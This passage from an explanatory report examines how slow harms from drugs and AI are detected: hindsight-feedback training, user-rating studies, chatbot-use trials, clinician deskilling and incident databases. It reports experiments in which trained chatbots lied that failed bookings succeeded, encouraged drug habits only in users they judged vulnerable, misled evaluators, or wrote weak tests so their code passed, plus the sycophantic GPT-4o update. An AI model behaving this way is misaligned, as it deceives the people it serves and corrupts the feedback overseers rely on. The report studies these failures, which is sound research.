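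2. A comparison group that did not receive the treatment. VIGOR had one, but its members took naproxen instead of a placebo, which allowed Merck to argue that naproxen explained the difference. The CAR-T studies follow only treated patients, so for cancers without the inserted gene, researchers have to estimate how many would have occurred anyway.
3. Outcomes and a time horizon fixed in advance. The definitions in the polyp trial stopped anyone from reclassifying awkward heart attacks after seeing the results. The 18-month split, which nobody had planned, left a misleading impression that rofecoxib was safe for short-term use.
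4. Somebody with a duty to keep looking and the power to act.

Graham's testimony is mostly about the last of these. He said that the FDA office that approved rofecoxib was also responsible for restricting it, while his own office could only try to persuade it. By his account, a senior official asked him eight days before the withdrawal why he had even thought to study heart attacks, since the FDA had already changed the label. He also objected that the agency treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain it was not. A lower standard would catch more harms, but it would also remove more good drugs over coincidences, which is the drawback Wildavsky warned about.

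Funding is a persistent obstacle to long-term studies. Crisafulli and colleagues complain that short-term grants often pay for work on linking reports and records, which needs staff and upkeep for decades. The polyp trial had generous funding because Merck hoped to find a new use for its drug.

| Harm | Time from approval or launch to strong evidence | People exposed by then | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
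| Heart attacks from rofecoxib | 5 years | More than 80 million worldwide | 2,586 patients at 108 centres, for up to three years each |
| Meningioma from injected medroxyprogesterone | 32 years | Millions | Existing insurance records of 108,366 women |
| T-cell cancers after CAR-T | 6 years | More than 27,000 doses in the United States | Case reports, genetic tests and 15-year studies |

Estimates of the damage from rofecoxib vary widely. Graham's study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. When he used the risks from Merck's trials instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought that 30% to 40% of those people had probably died. His superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes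 worldwide. They multiplied the trial's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. Their estimate is probably too high, because the trial patients took the drug for more than two years on average and many ordinary users took it for much less time.

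## Experiments on training AI with immediate and delayed feedback

Unlike researchers who study drugs, researchers who study AI training can choose when a rater learns the outcome. They can train one copy of a model on ratings people give right after a conversation and another on ratings people give once they know how things turned out, then compare the two. If quick approval rewards behaviour that does damage later, the first copy should serve people worse.

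### Rating a chatbot before and after the purchase

*RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate and delayed feedback for training chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chooses between three products of one kind, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table of prices and features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features, so they have to ask the chatbot.

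True utility is the paper's measure of how well the customer does. It is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something that fails their requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. If a customer requires 8K resolution and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Let s be the true state of the world, here the features of the televisions, and let z be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends. EU(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is s and they act on z. Then

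foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

E is an average over possible states of the world. In the first line, those states come from b, the customer's own beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. In the second, they come from a world model that predicts outcomes from its own information, w, which excludes the conversation. The customer's state of mind still determines what they buy, but it no longer affects the estimate of how good the purchase is.

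Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. A chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one does, and the customer, who is 90% sure this is true, buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. After an honest answer the customer would buy nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie, while training on hindsight penalises it. The world model can make mistakes about televisions without bringing back the incentive to lie, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says.

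During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on immediate judgements, the smaller model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. After training on judgements made once the simulated customer knew whether its purchase met the requirement, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

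#### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on 200 people, half with each version. Each person asked about features or prices in one shopping scenario, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

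| Model trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, with the worse model slightly ahead. A company that saw only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the model that served people better. Among people who used the RLHF model, the immediate rating had no significant correlation with true utility.

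The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the delay was very short. The median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes, and the purchases were imaginary. The outcome was also clear and easy to trace to the chatbot, unlike most slow harms. The task rewards lying, since the customer can't check the answer and a false "yes" makes a sale. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary conversations offer the same opportunity.

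Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far hindsight can go wrong when it covers only N steps into the future. The error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

γ^(N+1) × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. The limit is reassuring only if N is large or people care little about the future. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.999, so that a harm a year away counts for about 69% as much as one today. A rater with a month of hindsight could still miss up to 97% of the largest possible difference. Getting that below 5% would take about eight years.

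Hindsight can also miss a harm that has already happened. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher met the requirement, so a rater who learned only about the purchase would be satisfied and never find out about the wasted $180. Liang and colleagues got better results when raters saw the facts about every product, but real customers seldom have that information.

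### Earlier experiments, and one that failed a check

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on users' approval could lead a model to lie about outcomes. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see and didn't like hearing about. The trained model often told them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually discover the truth, but only after giving the rating.

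In another task, simulated users talked to a therapy-style chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded replies that encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognise those users from what they wrote about themselves, encouraged their habit, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A tester whose questions gave no hint of vulnerability would have been unlikely to find the fault.

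Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. That would be harder to catch in practice, because few people complain about a trip they decided not to take.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. Harmful behaviour also increased in models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, so the results do not depend on one model.

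In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF, the models' work was hardly more often correct, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of it. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70%.

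Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked that version in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* and found that its training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, was not given the stories at all, so it could reward little except persuasiveness. When the researchers restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%.

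They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The issue was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They also don't dispute that training on users' ratings can reward misleading replies, and Carroll was one of the two lead researchers on the study of manipulation.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. Their result is now weak evidence about well-run training. But for slow harms, their flawed set-up may be a closer analogy than well-run training would be. If a reply's consequences are three years away, neither the model nor the rater has the information that would show whether it was good, so the rater can only reward how good it sounds.

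### Newer models and real raters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two newer 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They measured five kinds of harmful content for each model, and nine of the ten measurements got worse. Some of the changes are too small to mean much. For one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, or from about 9 to 13 pitches if each of the 1,024 test products had one, and chance could easily produce that difference. The share of the same model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but disinformation became less common in the other model's posts.

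*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real people. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings that people had given to chatbots two years earlier. Then 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to several versions of the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the versions trained on the ratings to the original model. Those versions were also more sycophantic, wordier, and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may do harm in the long term, but they did not follow people long enough to find out.

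In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also tested simulated raters by having a language model play each participant and repeat the whole study. The simulations ranked the versions in roughly the same order as people did, but predicted individuals' choices poorly. Liang and colleagues had found that their simulated customer agreed perfectly with human participants, but they compared its choices with the majority's in only ten scenarios. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to measure what most people like, but much less reliable for finding the few people whom a chatbot harms.

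*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, argues that ratings from a single session mostly reward replies for improving the user's mood, even when disagreement or an uncomfortable truth would help the user more. The results from *PRISM-X* fit this claim, but testing it would require measuring how people are doing months later.

All the models in these experiments were far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. A larger model may have more knowledge to draw on and so bluff less. It may also be better at predicting what a particular rater wants to hear.

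### The GPT-4o update

The best evidence from a large commercial model is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not said how much of the effect came from the ratings.

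OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and also said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Some of its expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its release process had no test for sycophancy and its other tests looked good, so it relied on the trial users' approval and released the model.

A few people sensed this fault before release, and it was obvious within days of release. The episode is evidence that training on quick approval can make a real product worse. It is much weaker evidence that such training can hide harm for years, because heavy flattery puts many people off as soon as they see it. Milder flattery, or flattery aimed only at people who enjoy it, might have lasted much longer.

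OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but people can also stay satisfied with a product that is slowly harming them.

### Asking people again later

To collect later judgements, a developer has to reach users again once they know more. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who imagined the student planning a summer trip, built a browser extension that does this. When someone finishes a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, the extension prompts them to rate it. If it later detects an email that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

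In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' trial, eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

Only one of the five qualities, trust, changed significantly (p = 0.045). If none had really changed and the five were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 23% of the time. The ratings came from only eight people, who may have become more critical because the study kept asking them to reflect. The trial shows that the method can work, but gives only a rough idea of how much later ratings differ.

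Collecting enough delayed ratings seems feasible when the delay is short. At the same rate, about 1,240 people could provide 11,000 delayed ratings in two weeks, which is as many as the comparisons Liang and colleagues used for each task. Longer delays are harder because models change and the people worst affected may have stopped answering. The method also needs an event to prompt the second question, and there is no such event when someone becomes lonelier.

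A chatbot can also influence the feedback that real users give in hindsight. It could not influence the simulated hindsight in Liang and colleagues' experiment, because their world model never saw the conversation. A real user took part in the conversation and may have had fifty more before giving feedback. If a company trains on ratings collected a month later, it rewards whatever raises those ratings, including making people attached to the product. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much.

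### Judging the action instead of the result

Developers can avoid both the wait and this incentive by rating what a model does instead of what happens afterwards. In process supervision, for example, raters judge each step of a piece of work. Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested this on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one automatic checker on ratings of individual steps and another on whether final answers were right, then had each pick the best of many attempted solutions. The checker trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers. But step-by-step ratings are expensive, and El and Zou note that they are rarely available.

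Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to AI agents in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, A₁:

r₁ + A₁

The overseer can think as far ahead as they like when deciding whether to approve an action, but the agent gets no reward for a plan that succeeds later in a way the overseer did not expect. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software, and was rewarded if the software passed. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this because a weak test earned little approval when the model wrote it, and the later reward did not count towards that step.

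MONA was designed to stop agents from gaming their rewards over several steps, and the paper does not test it on slow harms to users. It would remove an agent's incentive to make people dependent in order to get better ratings next month. But it also prevents the agent from learning a good long-term strategy that its overseer fails to recognise.

The larger problem with slow harms is that the overseer has to predict them. Doctors reviewing a prescription for DES in 1950 would probably have approved it, because nobody knew what it would do to the patient's daughter. Developers could use late outcomes to teach overseers what to reject, without training the model directly on those outcomes. That would avoid rewarding manipulation, but the overseers couldn't learn from the outcomes until the first harms had appeared.

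## Trials and follow-up studies of people who use AI

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects people's social lives, skills and work, mostly over a few weeks or months.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can avoid waiting years by asking people who already use AI to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

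Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. If scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of people count as severely lonely, the same fall for everyone would reduce that share to about 8.4%. Nobody would notice a change this small in one person, but among 100 million users it would mean about 1.6 million fewer severely lonely people.

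The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. They worked about as much as the one-day group and did not differ significantly from it in mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When the 14-day group was asked to describe what had changed, about 42% of the answers mentioned better social interactions, and about the same share mentioned little or no change.

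This was a dechallenge test, like stopping a drug to see whether the patient recovers. It included hundreds of people and a randomly assigned comparison group, so the result is much more convincing than one person's experience of stopping. Because participants were already regular users, the researchers could look for harm that had built up slowly without having to wait for it.

A dechallenge can detect only harm that recedes before the trial ends. If someone had lost a friendship after years of asking ChatGPT instead of the friend, two weeks without ChatGPT would probably not restore it. The test also can't show that ChatGPT made people lonely, because anyone who loses a familiar tool has to ask other people for more help, and may temporarily have more company than before they ever used it.

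Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. The researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most dependent on it. By the end, 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, perhaps because the 14-day group stood to earn much more. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results.

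Two weeks after the break ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. This is hard to interpret, because if current use of AI causes loneliness, the loneliness should return when people resume. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, which might explain the result, but among people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, there was no significant difference in use. The break may have left people with new social habits, or part of the effect may have come from something other than the absence of AI.

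At the follow-up, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither effect had been significant when the break ended, so a study that stopped then would have missed both.

Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts. That would fit a harm that builds up over years, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and researchers cannot go back and randomly assign people to start in 2023.

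### Giving people a chatbot to talk to

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The chatbot group felt a somewhat stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

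With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't contradict the much smaller effect that Zhao and colleagues found. But it is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of light use cause most people serious social harm.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. But these people's scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were not significantly different. A company that relied on what these users said might conclude that its product was improving their social lives, even though the questionnaire showed no sign of it.

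*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, four-week trial. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with or without a voice, and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

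Both results come from the same trial, but only the first compares randomly assigned groups. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) also points out that the trial had no group without AI, so it could show whether one version was worse than another but not whether talking to a chatbot was worse than not talking to one.

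Zhao and colleagues' trial helps test the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. If time spent with a chatbot caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the break had about the same effect however much time people had been spending on AI each day. This gives some reason to suspect that the link partly runs the other way, from loneliness to heavy use. The test is indirect because it relies on participants' own estimates of their use, and they mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

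Other experiments have found benefits. According to De Freitas, who ran some of them, talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness, about as well as talking to a stranger and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness-oriented companion app reported better well-being than students who did not. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

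An app could in principle cheer someone up every evening and still leave them lonelier after a year, if those evenings replaced time with friends. A one-week experiment cannot rule this out or provide evidence that it happens.

### A year of companion chatbots

The longest of these studies of social life, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later.

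A year later, about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used them intensively at the start were less likely to have quit, used them more for companionship, and told the chatbots more about themselves. This is some evidence that heavy use becomes a lasting habit, though that habit is not necessarily a dependence that people would be better off without.

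Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between heavy use at the start and lower well-being a year later, but they did find an indirect one. People who started as heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. For intensity of use, the indirect link was 0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to account for most of the link.

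The study's timing is a weakness because Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and well-being. Chatbots may have displaced friends, as they propose. But people who lost friends or became depressed during the year might also have seen fewer people and turned to chatbots, and the survey answers would look much the same.

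The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and lighter chatbot use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out. The researchers also had no access to Character.AI's internal records, so they could not tell whether changes to the product during the year had affected people.

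The trial by Zhao and colleagues strengthens the case for displacement. People who stopped using AI in that trial saw more of other people, and random assignment makes this much harder to explain by sociable people using AI less. The two studies share several researchers and concern different products, so a separate team should repeat the trial with users of companion apps.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

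The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

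Before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

None of the doctors could easily have noticed this. On average, each did about 34 unaided examinations in the second period and found growths in about eight patients, compared with about ten at the old rate. A difference of two over three months is well within chance variation, and a patient whose growth the doctor missed would have no symptoms to report, perhaps for years.

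Examinations with AI found growths in 25.3% of patients. Comparing only aided and unaided examinations after the AI arrived would have made it appear to improve detection by about 3 percentage points, although doctors using it found no more growths than they had without it the previous autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that declining performance without AI explains part of the benefit in many earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had already used AI.

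The fall may also have had other causes. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. If busier doctors hurried, they might have found fewer growths even if they had never used AI. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjustment may not have removed all the effects of this. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

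The discussion of skill retention in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost clinical skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that looked for a lasting effect. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a growth at least 5 mm across.

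| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, though, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

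Both studies can be right. In Poland, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm fades once the AI is gone. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill, given that the Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but it would still matter to patients whose doctor works without AI that day.

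Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors were at little risk of losing skill to the AI because they paid it little attention. The AI did not help them find more growths while it was on. A longer study in Japan is also reassuring, although it did not assign doctors or patients at random. It followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates kept improving at unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change.

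### People who are still learning

Beginners face a different risk, that of never learning a skill that AI supplies for them. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI, but lost most of that advantage when the researchers took the AI away. They evidently had not learned to spot everything the AI had been pointing out.

The beginners may even have learned less than they would have without AI. On average, their examinations in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first, and a beginner might be expected to improve with that much extra practice. The lack of a significant change could therefore hide some loss. To test this, Pedersen and colleagues would have needed a second group of beginners who trained without AI for the same period. The result is also imprecise, because three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

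Randomised trials of AI tutors have such comparison groups, and their results differ widely. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from the site without it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

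All three trials used random assignment, so their results probably differ because the students, the tutors and how people used them differed. A teacher who directs the work can stop students from using a tutor just to get answers. The harm at the university appeared soon enough to affect a final grade, where a teacher or dean could find it. A student who passes the course but can't do the next one without AI would be harder to detect.

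### Twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually complete records of their work, which should make slow faults easier to find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted (undid) did not rise.

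This is good evidence against a flood of obviously broken code. But if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same while output doubles, the number of reverted changes doubles too. People told to double their output may also split their work into smaller pieces, so twice as many changes may not mean twice as much useful software.

Developers usually revert a change when it breaks something soon afterwards and they can trace the problem to it. They have less reason to revert code that works but duplicates other code, contains a security hole that nobody has found, or will be hard to modify in two years. By the time such a fault causes trouble, other code may depend on the change, so developers are more likely to fix the fault with a new change than to revert the old one. The share of reverted changes also doesn't measure whether developers still understand the software they maintain.

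### How long a study needs to be

The harms people worry about could take much longer to develop than the studies have lasted. The last column of this table gives rough guesses of how long they take, because nobody has measured this.

| Suspected harm | Longest study described above | Time the harm might take |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness from general assistants | About 4 weeks | Years |
| Weaker friendships from companion apps | About 12 months | Years |
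| Loss of skill among experienced doctors | 3 to 4 years | A career |
| Skills that students never acquire | A university course | Until they need the skill |

Short studies are especially inefficient at finding harm that accumulates. Suppose regular use of an AI tool lowers some ability by 0.02 standard deviations a month. After five years the loss would be 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to roughly the bottom eighth. After three months it would be only 0.06, and a trial would need about 4,400 people per group to detect it reliably. After a year it would be 0.24, and a trial would need about 270 people per group, a sixteenth as many.

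Dropouts reduce this advantage but do not remove it. If a year-long trial lost 63% of its participants, as Zhang and colleagues' study did, it would have to recruit about 730 people per group to finish with 270. That is still far fewer than 4,400, but the result would be misleading if the people harmed most were the most likely to leave. The calculation also assumes that the harm builds up steadily. If no harm appeared in the first year, a three-month trial would find nothing, however many people took part.

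Keeping people to their assigned group for a year would be harder than recruiting them. Paying 730 people to stay off AI for a year would cost about $1.5 million at the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, and many who would accept that rate for two weeks would refuse it for a year. People whose jobs require AI could not take part. Zhao and colleagues also expect trials that introduce AI to new users to become harder, because fewer and fewer people have never used it.

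## What AI incident reports and usage records show and miss

Incident reports and companies' usage records cover far more people than any trial, and nobody has to pay participants to stay. Three public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Volunteers send news articles, legal filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which describe an incident. People also submit and review cases for AIAAIC, a similar collection. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage.

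By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event involving alleged harm or near harm, and AIAAIC requires an incident to be sudden. The OECD's definition also allows a "series of events", which could in principle include a slow harm. But the OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can split a story that unfolds over months into several incidents.

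Before a harm can enter a database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The chances of passing these six stages multiply. If a dramatic accident had a 90% chance of passing each stage and a slow harm had a 30% chance, about 53% of the accidents would reach the database, but only about 0.07% of the slow harms. The framework gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, a case the database would probably miss. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

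### What reaches the databases

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and kept 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two kinds of harm, who suffered it, and everything that had gone wrong.

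Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, undisclosed or unwelcome use to 80, and false statements by the AI to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI, such as women whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to imitations of their executives.

Both databases define an incident as a single event, so Li and colleagues expected them to miss harms that build up over time. They also chose not to guess whether an incident was part of a slower harm. They point out that weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation may mostly affect the people who use AI. The finding that outsiders suffer most of the harm may therefore partly result from what the databases leave out.

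Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in a larger study of reports about children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Two people classified each case by the main harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the most direct cause. The two agreed only moderately about causes, so Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

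| Main harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation and dignity, mostly sexualised images and sexual exploitation | 475 |
| Psychological harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy | 135 |
| Physical harm | 85 |
| All other kinds | 115 |
| Not enough information to classify | 112 |

Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of the harms AI does to children. Reporting favours "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events", while dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces anything to report.

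The database does include some slow harms, such as the 79 psychological cases that involved addiction or compulsive use. A slow harm can be recorded when a lawsuit or a regulator's announcement turns months of use into a dated event, or when it ends in a sudden tragedy. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for several months and then died by suicide. They note that such a relationship can develop without any single message breaking a safety rule. If he had become withdrawn and fallen behind at school but not died, the case would probably never have reached a database.

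### Setting harm against exposure

The classification framework can also help judge whether an AI system is becoming more dangerous or only more widely used. An analyst defines a countable harm, estimates how many times it occurred in each of two periods, and compares those counts with the number of opportunities for it to occur. In the main example, the opportunities are conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harms are the conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

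| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

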